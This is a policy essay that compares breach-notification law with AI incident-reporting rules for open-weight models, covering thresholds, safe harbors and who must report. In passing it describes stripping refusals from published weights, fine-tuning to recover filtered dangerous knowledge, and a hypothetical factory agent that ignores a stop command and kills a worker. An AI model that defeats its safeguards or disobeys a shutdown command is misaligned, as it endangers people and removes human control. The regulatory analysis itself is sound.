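The US health rule manages the volume of reports by splitting them by the number of people affected. If a breach affects 500 or more people, the provider must report it to HHS when it notifies the patients, without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovery. If more than 500 of those affected live in one state, the provider must also tell prominent news outlets there. The HHS Office for Civil Rights lists these large breaches on a public website and investigates all of them.

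A provider may save up its reports of smaller breaches and submit them once a year, within 60 days of the end of the year in which it discovered them. If a clinic discovered on January 2, 2024 that it had sent one patient's results to another, HHS might not hear about it until March 1, 2025. The clinic would still have to notify the patient within 60 days, because that limit applies whatever the size of the breach.

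In 2024, the 663 large breaches affected about 243 million people, about 192 million of them victims of a single ransomware attack on a company that processes health claims. The 74,299 small breaches affected about 341,000 people, fewer than five each on average.

The HHS Office for Civil Rights investigated all 663 large breaches but only two of the small ones. It had announced in August 2016 that its regional offices also investigated smaller breaches "as resources permit" (HHS Office for Civil Rights, 2016). Resources have often been short, and The Hill reports that the office carried out no audits in 2021 because it lacked the money.

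The criteria announced in 2016 are still a useful template. According to the law firm Hinshaw's *Small Breaches Matter Too*, the regional offices would consider the sensitivity of the data, whether hackers were involved, and whether many reports from one organisation raised similar issues. They could also consider whether an organisation had reported fewer small breaches than similar ones, which matters because a hospital that reports none may not be looking for them.

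National Law Review explains this approach by arguing that a provider with five breaches in a year, each affecting 200 people, probably has worse security than one with a single breach affecting 1,000. Yet only the single breach would trigger a prompt report and an automatic investigation. The office had already shown that it would act on smaller breaches by reaching a $50,000 settlement over one that affected 441 people.

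### Harm from a public model, spread over many small cases

Suppose someone fine-tunes an open-weight model to write messages that convincingly impersonate a victim's bank, then uploads the modified model. Hundreds of unconnected fraudsters download it, and 30,000 people lose $400 each. SB 53 would not require a report, because its mass-harm threshold applies to single incidents and is far higher than even the combined loss of $12 million.

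A two-track rule could require a prompt report of any single grave case and a periodic count of the rest. The developer would not have to decide whether each fraud was serious. The authority would not need a form for every victim, as long as the count showed which model was involved and what people had used it for.

Copying the health rule's method of counting would not be enough, however, because HHS counts the people affected by each breach separately. A hospital that sends one letter to the wrong address on each of 600 occasions has 600 small breaches and no large one. For the bank fraud, the authority would need to add up cases that involved the same derivative, and perhaps require a prompt report once the total passed a set number. Deciding which cases belong together would be easy if every victim named the same derivative, but much harder if each fraudster had altered it slightly.

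Small cases may not add up to much. In health care, small breaches accounted for only about 0.14% of the people affected in 2024. But a hospital's small breaches are mostly isolated mistakes, whereas many people who intend harm can use the same derivative model. Nobody has comparable figures for open-weight models, and a periodic count of small cases would be one way to get them.

Without such a count, small cases are the most likely to go missing. Bisogni and colleagues compared the sizes of the breaches that became public under different state laws. In states where companies had to inform neither the Attorney General nor the credit agencies, the median breach involved 2,929 records. The median was 6,000 where companies informed an Attorney General who did not publish the notices and did not have to inform credit agencies. It was lowest where the Attorney General published the notices. When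 the public has to rely on victims to speak up, it tends to hear only about breaches with many victims. Someone who has lost $400 to a fraud is unlikely to know that a language model wrote the message, so these cases would be even easier to miss.

The health rule also depends on an organization's ability to discover its own incidents, which an open-weight developer lacks. A hospital can discover misdirected letters because its staff sent them and the patients know whom to call. A developer would count only the complaints that reached it, so a low count could mean that the model was rarely misused or that nobody knew where to complain.

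HHS can treat an unusually low number of reports from a hospital as a warning because it can compare similar hospitals. Open-weight models differ much more in how many people use them and for what. Download counts would give a rough basis for comparison, but one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

A periodic count would also need enough detail for an authority to find the important cases. In 2024 hacking caused 885 of the small health breaches, about 1%, but accounted for 23% of the people affected by small breaches. The HHS Office for Civil Rights could see this because its form requires providers to choose a cause for each breach. A total alone would not have separated the hacking cases from tens of thousands of others, such as misdirected letters and employees looking at records out of curiosity.

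## Safe harbors and exclusions

Under a harm threshold, a company must judge each incident on its facts, whereas a safe harbor sets a condition in advance and exempts anyone who meets it from a duty or gives them some protection. Lawyers use "safe harbor" for three different arrangements.

| Safe harbor | Condition | What the company or person gains | Behaviour it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for protected data | The thief can't read what he took | No duty to notify | Encrypting data |
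| Deemed compliance | The company follows another law's reporting rules | One set of rules instead of two | Reporting whatever the other law covers |
| Protection from liability | The company took reasonable precautions, or someone investigated in good faith | A defence in court, or freedom from retaliation | Investing in security and looking for problems |

Legislators can get much the same result as a safe harbor by writing an exclusion into a definition, so that certain events never become reportable. AI laws mostly do this.

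### Encryption and the stolen key

California's original breach statute required notice only for unencrypted data and didn't define encryption (Burdon, Reid and Low, *Encryption Safe Harbours and Data Breach Notification Laws*, 2010). Most states based their laws on California's. The exemption spares people pointless warnings and gives companies a reason to encrypt, but it makes sense only if the thief doesn't have the decryption key.

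In August 2006, a thief took a laptop from a nurse's car in Michigan. It held the names, Social Security numbers and care details of 28,400 patients. The data were encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer. *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) uses the case to show how carelessness can make encryption worthless. Under a blanket exemption for encrypted data, a hospital in that position would not have to warn its patients.

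Attackers can also break weak encryption when no key has been lost. The attackers who took 94 million records from the retailer TJX first got in through a wireless network that used an encryption method known to be insecure.

Burdon and colleagues describe two more cautious designs. Under a 2009 federal bill, a breach of encrypted data would have been presumed to pose no significant risk to customers unless there was evidence that the encryption method had been compromised. An Australian proposal treated adequate encryption as only one factor in deciding whether a breach could cause serious harm. They prefer the Australian approach, provided that companies also report every unauthorised acquisition of data to a regulator, which could then question a company's claim that its encryption had protected the data.

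Many states, including California, have kept the exemption for encrypted data but no longer apply it when the key is also stolen. The Sedona Conference would go a little further, excluding data encrypted to generally accepted industry standards unless the company later learns that someone defeated the encryption.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests should not excuse its developer the way encryption would, because anyone who downloads the weights can easily remove the refusals. Such an exemption would resemble the one for the nurse's laptop. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is closer to encryption, because it leaves less for an attacker to recover. O'Brien and colleagues found, however, that an attacker could get around the filtering by fine-tuning the model and supplying the missing documents. Any exemption for filtered models should therefore lapse, like the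 Sedona Conference's, once somebody shows that the protection has failed.

### What happened when hospitals adopted encryption

Miller and Tucker tested whether encryption reduced publicised data losses. They followed 4,325 American hospitals from 2005 to 2008, combining an annual survey of hospital technology with a list of breaches that volunteers compiled from news reports and public-records requests. In an average year, 1.9% of the hospitals had a publicised loss.

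Hospitals with encryption software were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to have a publicised data loss, after allowing for their size, finances and other technology. This could mean that hospitals with more valuable data were more likely both to lose it and to encrypt it. Miller and Tucker therefore looked for hospitals that had adopted encryption because of state law. A blanket exemption for encrypted data gives a hospital a reason to encrypt, and they argued that it should not otherwise affect how often the hospital loses data. Adoption rose from 38% to 52% in states that passed a law with such an exemption, and from 50% to 54% in states that passed a law without one. Using this difference, they estimated that encryption raised the chance of a publicised loss by 1.5 percentage points.

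Miller and Tucker found that publicised losses were more common in states with exemptions. An exemption also changes which losses hospitals have to disclose, but that should have made publicised losses rarer. The result held when they left out losses that had come to light through official state databases. They also checked states whose breach laws didn't apply to hospitals, and found that an encryption exemption there did not make hospitals more likely to adopt the software.

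The explanations are more speculative. Staff who believe that a laptop is encrypted may take less care of it. Managers may feel that they have dealt with security and neglect to control which employees can open patient files, though encryption does little against a dishonest employee who already has access. Hospitals that encrypted to gain a legal exemption may also have done so less thoroughly than those that wanted to protect patients.

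The evidence is stronger for employee dishonesty than for carelessness, because only the increase in fraud was statistically significant when Miller and Tucker separated the losses by cause in their stricter analysis. The technology survey recorded only whether a hospital used encryption at all, so the lost files may not have been encrypted. The study also measures publicized losses rather than harm, and a hospital that loses a well-encrypted laptop may make the news without endangering anybody.

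The findings also come from a period when lost and stolen equipment caused most hospital breaches. Only eight of the publicised losses involved hackers, who now cause most of the large ones.

### Later evidence on the exemption

In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) studied states that began to require notice if a thief took the key along with the encrypted data. Kesari compared each of these states with a weighted mix of states that had not changed their laws, chosen to match its earlier rate of identity-theft reports. After the change, reports were on average about 11% lower than the comparison predicted, the largest effect of any provision in the study.

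The Federal Trade Commission's data on identity theft cover only the cases that people report, and some states' agencies contribute more of them than others. Kesari's method works best with many years of data before each change, and the whole series covers only about twenty years. Even if the effect is real, it could have come from companies starting to guard their keys better, or from customers receiving warnings and protecting themselves.

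In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Greenwood and Vaaler (2023) found that neither the number nor the size of breaches fell after states passed notification laws, and that misuse of the data didn't fall later either. The result held across different types of law. It is hard to reconcile with Kesari's estimates, although Kesari isolated the effect of the rule on stolen keys.

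Surveys suggest that breach laws at least encouraged companies to buy encryption. Burdon and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 67% of American respondents said their organisations used encryption to limit the damage from breaches. In Australia, which then had no breach-notification law, the figure was 33%. Fewer than 7% of the Americans approached gave usable answers, so the comparison is rough.

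The exemption probably increased the use of encryption, but the evidence that it made data safer is much weaker. None of these studies counted the notices that companies avoided sending because of the exemption. The details of the exemption matter, because a law that bases it on whether the protection worked seems to do better than one that bases it only on whether the company installed the protection.

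### Deemed compliance

Under deemed compliance, a company that follows one law counts as having followed another. This saves it from filing the same report twice, but it can leave gaps if the two laws cover different events. Miller and Tucker list seven states whose breach laws excluded organisations covered by HIPAA. At the time, HIPAA had privacy and security rules but did not require organisations to notify patients of a breach. A hospital in Arizona that lost patient records in 2007 could therefore have had no duty to notify patients under either law.

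California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, also has a safe harbor. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and if it breaks that standard, it also breaks California's law. The federal standard need not require reports to California, so Cal OES could stop hearing about incidents that developers now have to report to it.

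Open-weight models could fall into a gap like the Arizona hospital's. The July text of the FRONTIER Act treats theft more strictly than California's law does, but its phrase about weapons assistance "that is not publicly available" could excuse developers of published models. If Congress passed that wording and Cal OES judged the law as a whole, it might reasonably call the federal law stricter. An open-weight developer could then choose the federal rule and escape the part of California's law that matters most for its model. Cal OES could avoid this by comparing the two laws one category at a time.

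### The exclusions in SB 53

The exclusions were among the changes lawmakers made to answer opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from shortly before the bill passed. Those changes also limited some types of incident to cases that caused actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Three of the exclusions are part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so they narrow the categories of mass harm and deception, which depend on that definition. They don't affect the duty to report a loss of control that injures someone.

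SB 53 excludes the risk from information that the public could find "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). The exclusion would apply if an attacker asked a downloaded model how to make a toxic chemical and it repeated a procedure from a library textbook. It probably wouldn't apply if the model combined scattered research papers into a working procedure and corrected the attacker's mistakes. The developer can seldom tell these cases apart, because the conversation took place on the attacker's computer. The statute also doesn't say who must prove that the exclusion applies.

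The exclusion requires a public source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't rely on a rival's model giving the same answer. But people post models' answers online, and the developer could later argue that a website containing its model's answer was a separate public source. A drafter could close this loophole by limiting the exclusion to information that was public before the model's release. The exclusion doesn't apply when a model carries out a cyberattack by itself, because the harm comes from what the model did rather than from information it supplied.

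SB 53 also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". People usually run downloaded models inside other software, including the automated hacking tools that the NCSC described, so the exclusion could come up often. It adds little legally, because the definition of catastrophic risk already requires a material contribution, but it gives a developer with little evidence about its model's role a reason not to report. If an attacker split a task among several models, each developer could say that its own model had contributed too little. The exclusion doesn't depend on whether the attacker could have used another model instead, so it is not a marginal-risk test.

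The remaining exclusion from catastrophic risk covers lawful activity by the federal government. A federal agency can download an open-weight model without telling the developer, so the developer would rarely know that this exclusion applied.

The evaluation carve-out applies to the deception category. Without it, a developer that tested its models for deception would have to report the incidents its tests produced, while one that never tested would have nothing to report. The carve-out therefore encourages testing, but it makes little difference to published models because the deception category barely covers them.

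However, copying the same wording into a trigger for newly discovered dangers would be a mistake. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could build attacks on Firefox and found that it could. A law that excluded such test results would exclude most of what people learn about published models before an attack.

### How the European Code treats published models

Commitment 6 of the EU Code requires signatories to protect their models against theft and unauthorised release. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The commitment also exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that the public can already download.

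Ending the theft duty when the weights are published makes sense, but someone could still tamper with the official copy afterwards. A security duty limited to that copy's integrity would remain useful, and the developer or its hosting platform could carry it out.

When one developer publishes a model's weights, the exemption for weaker models reduces the security required of other developers. Once Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, this commitment no longer required a signatory with a less capable model to protect it. The exemption will cover more models as open-weight models improve. This is reasonable for theft, since a thief would gain little that they couldn't download.

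The word "inferior" is less clear, because the Code doesn't specify whether a model must be weaker in every respect or only overall. A model could write worse software than Kimi K3.1 Pro but answer questions about dangerous viruses better. The Code's instruction to interpret its terms in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk favours comparing the dangerous abilities separately.

Neither exclusion lifts the duty to report serious incidents, which lasts for "the entire model lifecycle". The Code thus already separates protecting a model from reporting what it does. Its definition of monitoring fits open weights less well, because monitoring ends when the developer retires the model from the market. A closed model becomes unavailable when its developer switches it off, but an open-weight developer might delete its download page, call the model retired and stop monitoring while thousands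 of copies remained in use.

### Should publication itself be a safe harbor?

Some people want to exempt open-weight models from reporting duties altogether, and part of their case is sound. Rules about theft and unauthorised access protect secret weights, and published weights are no longer secret. Developers also can't see what strangers do with their models, so a broad duty might lead them to report guesses, or discourage them from publishing at all.

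Openness also allows scrutiny. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that independent experts can examine open tools but not the inner workings of closed ones. Outsiders did not need the developer's cooperation to find out what GLM-5.3 could do to Firefox.

The committee adds that people can easily alter open tools and use them for harm, which is why the comparison with encryption fails. Encrypting files and publishing weights are both simple conditions that an authority can check, but encryption makes a theft less dangerous, while publishing weights gives every potential attacker access to the model.

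A general exemption would also let developers avoid reporting an earlier incident by publishing the model. Suppose a developer discovers on Monday that an intruder has copied an unreleased model, and that the model is better at designing attacks than anyone had expected. If publication removed the duty to report, the developer could release the weights on Wednesday and tell the authority nothing. Publication should not cancel a duty that has already arisen, however the law treats later events.

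Scrutiny by outside researchers doesn't replace reporting by developers. Researchers choose which models to study and may never look at the one that criminals prefer. They don't receive the complaints that users and victims send to the developer. The developer also knows how it trained the model and which tests it ran.

The argument from secrecy therefore justifies dropping theft of the published version from the list of reportable events, but not misuse or newly found capabilities, which never depended on secrecy. An exemption based on size would more directly address concerns about the burden on small developers, and the Code already allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies.

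### Protecting developers who look for misuse

A developer that searches for misuse of its own published model takes a risk it could avoid by not looking, because each case it finds may start a reporting deadline and give a victim evidence for a lawsuit.

Breach law has tried to change this kind of incentive by limiting liability. In August 2018 Ohio gave businesses a defence against data breach lawsuits if they had reasonably followed a recognised cybersecurity framework. A working group run by the Conference of Western Attorneys General (CWAG) argued for safe harbors of this kind. It expected them to encourage earlier reporting, because a company with good security could disclose a breach without risking liability.

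Ohio's defence depends on a company's security before the breach, so it gives careless companies no extra reason to report, even though they have the most to hide. CWAG's working group couldn't agree on which security standard to require, and its paper gives no figures on whether such a defence leads to more reports.

The AI rules protect developers in smaller ways. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of California's public records. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer that made such a statement about its model's safety would not break the rule if a later search proved it wrong. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. None of these provisions stops a victim from suing.

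Signatories to the Code are expected to monitor their models, for example by searching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of use, and by collecting information about breaches of a model's use restrictions. These methods work for published weights because they don't depend on the developer's own servers.

A law could go further and bar courts and regulators from treating a search, or a prompt report of what it found, as proof of fault. Victims could still argue that the developer should never have released the model. Full immunity for any reported harm would go too far, since a company could release a dangerous model and then protect itself by reporting the harm it caused.

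### Protecting outside researchers

Researchers can obtain public weights without permission, but they may need protection from the developer. For example, if a licence forbids removing safeguards, the developer could threaten to sue a researcher who removes a model's refusals to find out whether it can help make a biological weapon. Most of the popular open-weight models have permissive licences, so developers would usually have no grounds to sue, but the threat could still deter research on the models with the strictest terms.

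SB 53 offers such a researcher little protection. Members of the public may report incidents, but the law's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version also covered contractors, but lawmakers removed them.

The European Commission's text is more generous to independent evaluators. Signatories must give them free access to their most capable released models, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as no riskier than one already judged safe. Signatories may not retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential data and not threatening anyone with their findings. The developer's disclosure policy can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

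It isn't clear whether this safe harbor protects everyone who downloads a model. The Code lets developers provide access by publishing the weights, which suggests that it might. But it also lets them set criteria for choosing evaluators, and people who simply download a model haven't applied to be evaluators. For public weights, a better rule would protect anyone who met the conditions on conduct.

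During the 30-day delay, the developer of an open-weight model can warn hosting platforms and businesses that have built on the model, but it can't repair copies that other people hold. A researcher who tried to prove the point by uploading the altered weights would probably lose the Code's protection, which doesn't cover evaluators who intentionally use their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety.

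## Who must report, and when they count as knowing

Breach-notification laws usually divide duties between two parties, which the GDPR calls the controller and the processor. The controller is responsible for the data and answers to the people it describes, as a hospital does to its patients. The processor only handles the data for the controller, as a cloud host or payroll firm does.

The party that handles the data must tell the party responsible for it about a breach. The GDPR requires a processor to do this without undue delay, and HIPAA gives a hospital's contractor at most 60 days. The responsible party then assesses the breach and warns regulators and patients. A contractor may store files for 300 hospitals without knowing what they contain. Neither the contractor nor a hospital could write a useful warning alone, because the hospital knows its patients but can't see the contractor's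 servers.

This arrangement relies on contracts, which ensure that a contractor knows whose data it holds. The developer of an open-weight model has no such link to the people who run it. Someone who runs a derivative holds the evidence when it misbehaves, but may not know who trained the original.

### When a company counts as knowing

HIPAA treats a breach as discovered on the first day that anyone on a hospital's staff, other than the culprit, knew of it or would have known by using reasonable diligence. The hospital's 60 days to notify patients therefore start even if a junior employee knows of the breach and tells no one. If a contractor acts as the hospital's agent, its knowledge counts as the hospital's immediately. Otherwise the hospital's 60 days start when the contractor reports the breach, and because the contractor also has up to 60 days to report, patients could wait nearly four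 months.

Under European regulators' guidance on the GDPR, a company counts as aware of a breach once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that an incident has compromised personal data. A company that receives a tip may investigate briefly before the 72-hour reporting period begins, but it can't put off investigating.

Such tips are common. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* report, in 57% of the intrusions the security firm investigated in 2024, the victim first heard of the attack from someone else, such as the police, a security company, or the attackers themselves in a ransom note. Mandiant's clients are not typical, since they hire it for serious cases. But if organisations with their own logs and security staff so often learn of attacks from others, the developer of an open-weight model should expect to learn of nearly every incident this way.

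AI laws start the clock at different points.

| Rule | When the clock starts |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it has |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident |

Suppose a factory runs a maintenance agent on a downloaded model. On March 1 the agent ignores an operator's command to stop, and a worker dies. On March 4 the factory's engineer writes to the address on the model's download page, naming the model and describing the fault. Someone at the developer reads the message on March 9, and the developer reproduces the fault on March 20. Assume the death counts as a reportable loss of control under all three rules.

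In New York the engineer's message would probably support a reasonable belief, so the report would be due on March 12. Under the Code, which allows ten days after a death, it would be due on March 19. In California it would be due on March 24 if reading the message counts as discovering the incident, but on April 4 if discovery requires reproducing the fault. None of the three rules settles whether the five days the message went unread should count. Under HIPAA's reasonable diligence standard, at least some of them probably would.

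The Code's starting point for the reporting clock suits open-weight models best, because a developer may learn of a harm months before it learns that its model played a part. A developer might read about a power cut in the newspaper and learn six weeks later that the attackers had used its model, and the clock would start only then. The European Commission's text also covers cases where the developer only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, and it lets the developer file an incomplete report that notes what is missing.

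### What each party can see

Several parties may know something about an incident that involves a published model.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model, complaints sent to it, public derivatives | Anything on a private computer |
| Modifier | What it changed, and often why | What people do with the result |
| Hosting site | Uploads, accounts, download counts, complaints | Everything after the download |
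| Inference provider, a company that runs the model for customers | Customers' accounts, and their requests if it keeps logs | What customers do with the answers |
| Deployer, a business that builds the model into a product or uses it in its work | How the product behaves, and users' complaints | Whether the same fault has appeared elsewhere |
| Victim | The harm, and sometimes a message or malicious code | Which model was involved, if any |
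| Police | Seized computers and accounts | Cases that nobody reports |

The inference provider is the party most like a closed developer, since it can spot misuse and close accounts. It may also see a large share of the use of the biggest open-weight models. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so many users will rent access instead. Yet the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require nothing from an inference provider that has not trained a frontier model. If such a provider caught a customer using a model to plan a poisoning, it could tell the police, but these laws would not require it to file a report.

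Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service must already inform the police or the courts promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A sufficiently precise complaint can give the service knowledge of illegal material, but the act bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor, so a platform must act on what people tell it without having to inspect every upload. Tse and colleagues report that derivatives often lose the original model's use restrictions when someone uploads them again, so the labels on a platform's own pages are an unreliable guide to risk.

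The police may be the only people who obtain the attacker's altered weights. They have no general duty to tell the developer, and may want to keep the investigation secret. Breach laws often let the police delay a company's warning to its customers, but don't require the police to tell the company what they have found.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) argue that each party's responsibilities should reflect its actual control, access to information and ability to respond. They wrote their report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, for the World Internet Conference, a China-based body whose contributors include Alibaba and Huawei. For public weights, their principle would mean that inference providers reported dangerous customers, hosting sites reported tampered files, and developers reported newly found capabilities.

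When several parties share the duty to report, each may assume that another has already filed. Breach law avoids this by making one party responsible for the final notice, no matter who discovers the breach. Tse and colleagues call it an open question who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to cause harm. A reporting law can partly avoid that question, because filing a report need not mean accepting blame. New York's act, as reproduced by the insurance-industry publisher IRMI, lets large developers argue that someone else caused the damage.

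### How a developer can watch a released model

Tse and colleagues consider monitoring methods for open-weight models underdeveloped, and note that developers acknowledge this. They cite a March 2026 report from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, on how developers lose sight of their models after release.

The EU Code nevertheless expects signatories to monitor their models. The methods listed in Measure 3.5 include searching software repositories and known malware. Another method, logging a model's inputs and outputs, works only on servers that the developer runs. User feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, and public tests by outside researchers are also listed, and all of these work for published weights.

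Under Measure 9.1, signatories also review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must tell modifiers, users and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the developer or the authorities. This is the closest AI law comes to the contractor's duty, under breach-notification law, to tell the data's owner about a breach. It is weaker because the developer has to publicise a channel only if one exists, and nobody has to use it.

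The developer may also have indirect evidence of misuse. Tse and colleagues suggest that a company that sells access to a comparable closed model could monitor it for abuse and infer what people are doing with the published one. If criminals suddenly start asking the closed model to imitate a particular bank, some are probably asking the open model too. Developers that don't sell such access, such as a university group that only publishes weights, would not have this evidence.

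Developers can also search public repositories for derivatives of their models. Some researchers have proposed mapping these repositories into a searchable atlas. A developer could learn this way that 40 versions of its model with refusals removed had appeared in a month, but not what anyone did with them.

A developer that combined all these sources would still see mainly what people made public or chose to send it, so the quality of outside reports is unusually important.

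### Getting an outsider's report to the right place

Outsiders who find a problem often don't know where to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel applied to a given flaw.

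The forms had little in common. One of OpenAI's had seven fields, while the one run by the non-profit MITRE had 53. Only three of the 12 reporting systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report. The four forms from developers each covered only that developer's own systems, so anyone reporting a flaw that affected several companies' models had to fill in a different form for each company.

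Developers also complained that most forms asked only for the model's name. To fix a fault, they need to know the version, how the person accessed the model, and the location, because laws differ by place. A report about a derivative would need more, including where the reporter got the file and what the uploader claimed to have changed.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a single reporting form with six required fields. It sorts each report early and asks further questions only where they apply. The reporter can then send the report to several developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases at once, or download it and send it privately. The project's partners included Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

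A shared form would help those enforcing a reporting law as well as those filing reports. If a researcher sent the same dated report to the developer and the hosting site, neither could easily dispute later when it learned of the problem. The form would help researchers more than fraud victims, because it can't identify the right recipients when nobody knows which model was involved.

State agencies also accept reports from outsiders, but need not treat them the same as developers' reports. According to IRMI, New York's office must review incident reports from developers but "may" review those from the public. This is a sensible use of limited staff time for closed models, because the developer usually knows most. For open-weight models, the public's reports are better informed, but the office does not have to review them.

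### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Ordinary software raises many of the same problems as open weights. Copies run on customers' computers, attackers exploit them where the manufacturer can't see, and the manufacturer often learns of an attack from outsiders. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act still requires manufacturers to report, which makes it the closest working precedent for a product that people can copy freely.

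The act covers "products with digital elements", meaning most hardware and software sold in the EU. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited once there is "reliable evidence" that an attacker has used it against a system without the owner's permission.

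Suppose a company makes office routers, and a security firm shows it records of attackers using a flaw in one model to enter customers' networks. Once the company becomes aware of this, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Its final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For a severe incident, the final report is instead due a month after the 72-hour notification. The reports go to a national incident response team and, normally, to ENISA at the same time.

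The trigger has no harm threshold, so the manufacturer doesn't have to find out how much attackers stole. The manufacturer has to notify only once for each exploited flaw, however many times attackers use it. A researcher who demonstrates a flaw in a laboratory doesn't trigger the duty, because no malicious actor has exploited it.

The act ties the reporting duty to products in use. Brombach (2026) explains in *CRA Reporting* that problems confined to a manufacturer's development or internal systems matter only if they compromise, or could compromise, products in use. The theft clauses in AI laws instead protect the developer's internal copy of the model.

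The definition would need changing before it could cover misuse of open weights. A criminal who runs a downloaded model on his own computer has the owner's permission, because he owns the computer. The act's wording would cover an attacker who tricked a company's AI agent into leaking files, or who planted a backdoor in weights the company had installed. It wouldn't cover a fraudster who used the model as its licence allowed, or a gang that removed its refusals.

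The final deadline also depends on a remedy, because the 14 days begin only when one becomes available. A router company can issue an update, and most customers who install it will be safe. The developer of a published model can release a safer version, but a person misusing the old one has no reason to switch. If no remedy ever became available, the authority would have only the 72-hour notification.

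#### Lighter duties for open-source stewards

The act sets lighter rules for organisations that support open-source software without selling it, such as non-profit foundations, than for manufacturers. It calls these organisations open-source software stewards. Their reporting duties begin on December 11, 2027, 15 months after those of manufacturers, and apply only to the extent that the stewards are involved in developing a product. The act also exempts them from fines. Volunteers who contribute code without a commercial purpose have no reporting duty.

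Most leading open-weight developers would look more like manufacturers than stewards. Moonshot and Z.AI, for example, sell access to models that they also publish. A non-profit laboratory that releases weights for research would be closer to a steward. If the reporting duty depends on what an organisation does, rather than on whether its product is free, a large company is not exempt merely because it lets people download its model.

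#### The first months of reporting

Reporting began on September 11, 2026, and ENISA opened its reporting platform the same day. In the platform's first version, which was available only in English, a company with several affected products had to type each notification into a web form (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

ENISA's October update shows how hard it is to count a deadline from the moment of knowledge, even in a purpose-built system. The platform's counter for the 72-hour notification starts when the manufacturer files its early warning, rather than when it became aware, and allows 48 hours. A company that files its warning two hours after becoming aware would see its notification marked overdue 22 hours too soon. ENISA plans to correct this.

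Manufacturers did not have to report exploitation they knew about before September 11. But if a company learns after that date that attackers are exploiting an old flaw, it must report the exploitation, even if the flaw was already public. A law on open-weight models would need a similar rule, since thousands of copies would already be in circulation when it took effect.

The act also lets anyone voluntarily report weaknesses, threats and near misses, but the platform doesn't yet accept such reports. ENISA warns that submissions from anyone but a manufacturer may be marked invalid, and directs other reporters to their national response team. ENISA's October update gives no count of notifications, and its first report on trends is due within 24 months of the start of reporting, so nobody outside the system can yet judge whether manufacturers are reporting too much or too little.

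### Who falls outside the rules

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold. But California requires reports only of incidents involving "frontier models", so an incident involving a model below the threshold would not be reportable.

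This gap matters more for open-weight models, because developers with less computing power keep up by training efficiently. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro with fewer than 10^26 operations, California's law would not cover the model, even though AISI found that it matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on simulated attacks.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, a tenth of the American figure. The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only five to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They suggested that the Commission raise the threshold, consider capabilities as well as computing power, or let developers contest the presumption quickly. The American threshold may therefore miss dangerous models, while the European one may capture many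 ordinary ones. A threshold based on capability would fit the purpose better, but developers can count operations before release, whereas capability tests can be wrong.

New York requires every frontier developer to report, but IRMI's text of the act provides for civil penalties only against a *large* one, meaning a developer with annual revenue above $500 million. California does the same. A smaller company that trained a model above the computing threshold, published it and ignored the duty to report would break the law without facing a fine under it. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

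#### People who modify a model

In the EU, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, if the change is significant enough. Tse and colleagues describe the test as whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest, as a guide, checking whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

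Hardly anyone who removes safeguards will come near that figure. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, the attack on the filtered models took 17 hours on two chips. The guide therefore exempts nearly all hobbyists, which is reasonable, but it also exempts a professional team that turns a published model into a product for criminals. Such a team would be unlikely to report itself, so the duty would have to fall on whoever hosts or finds its files.

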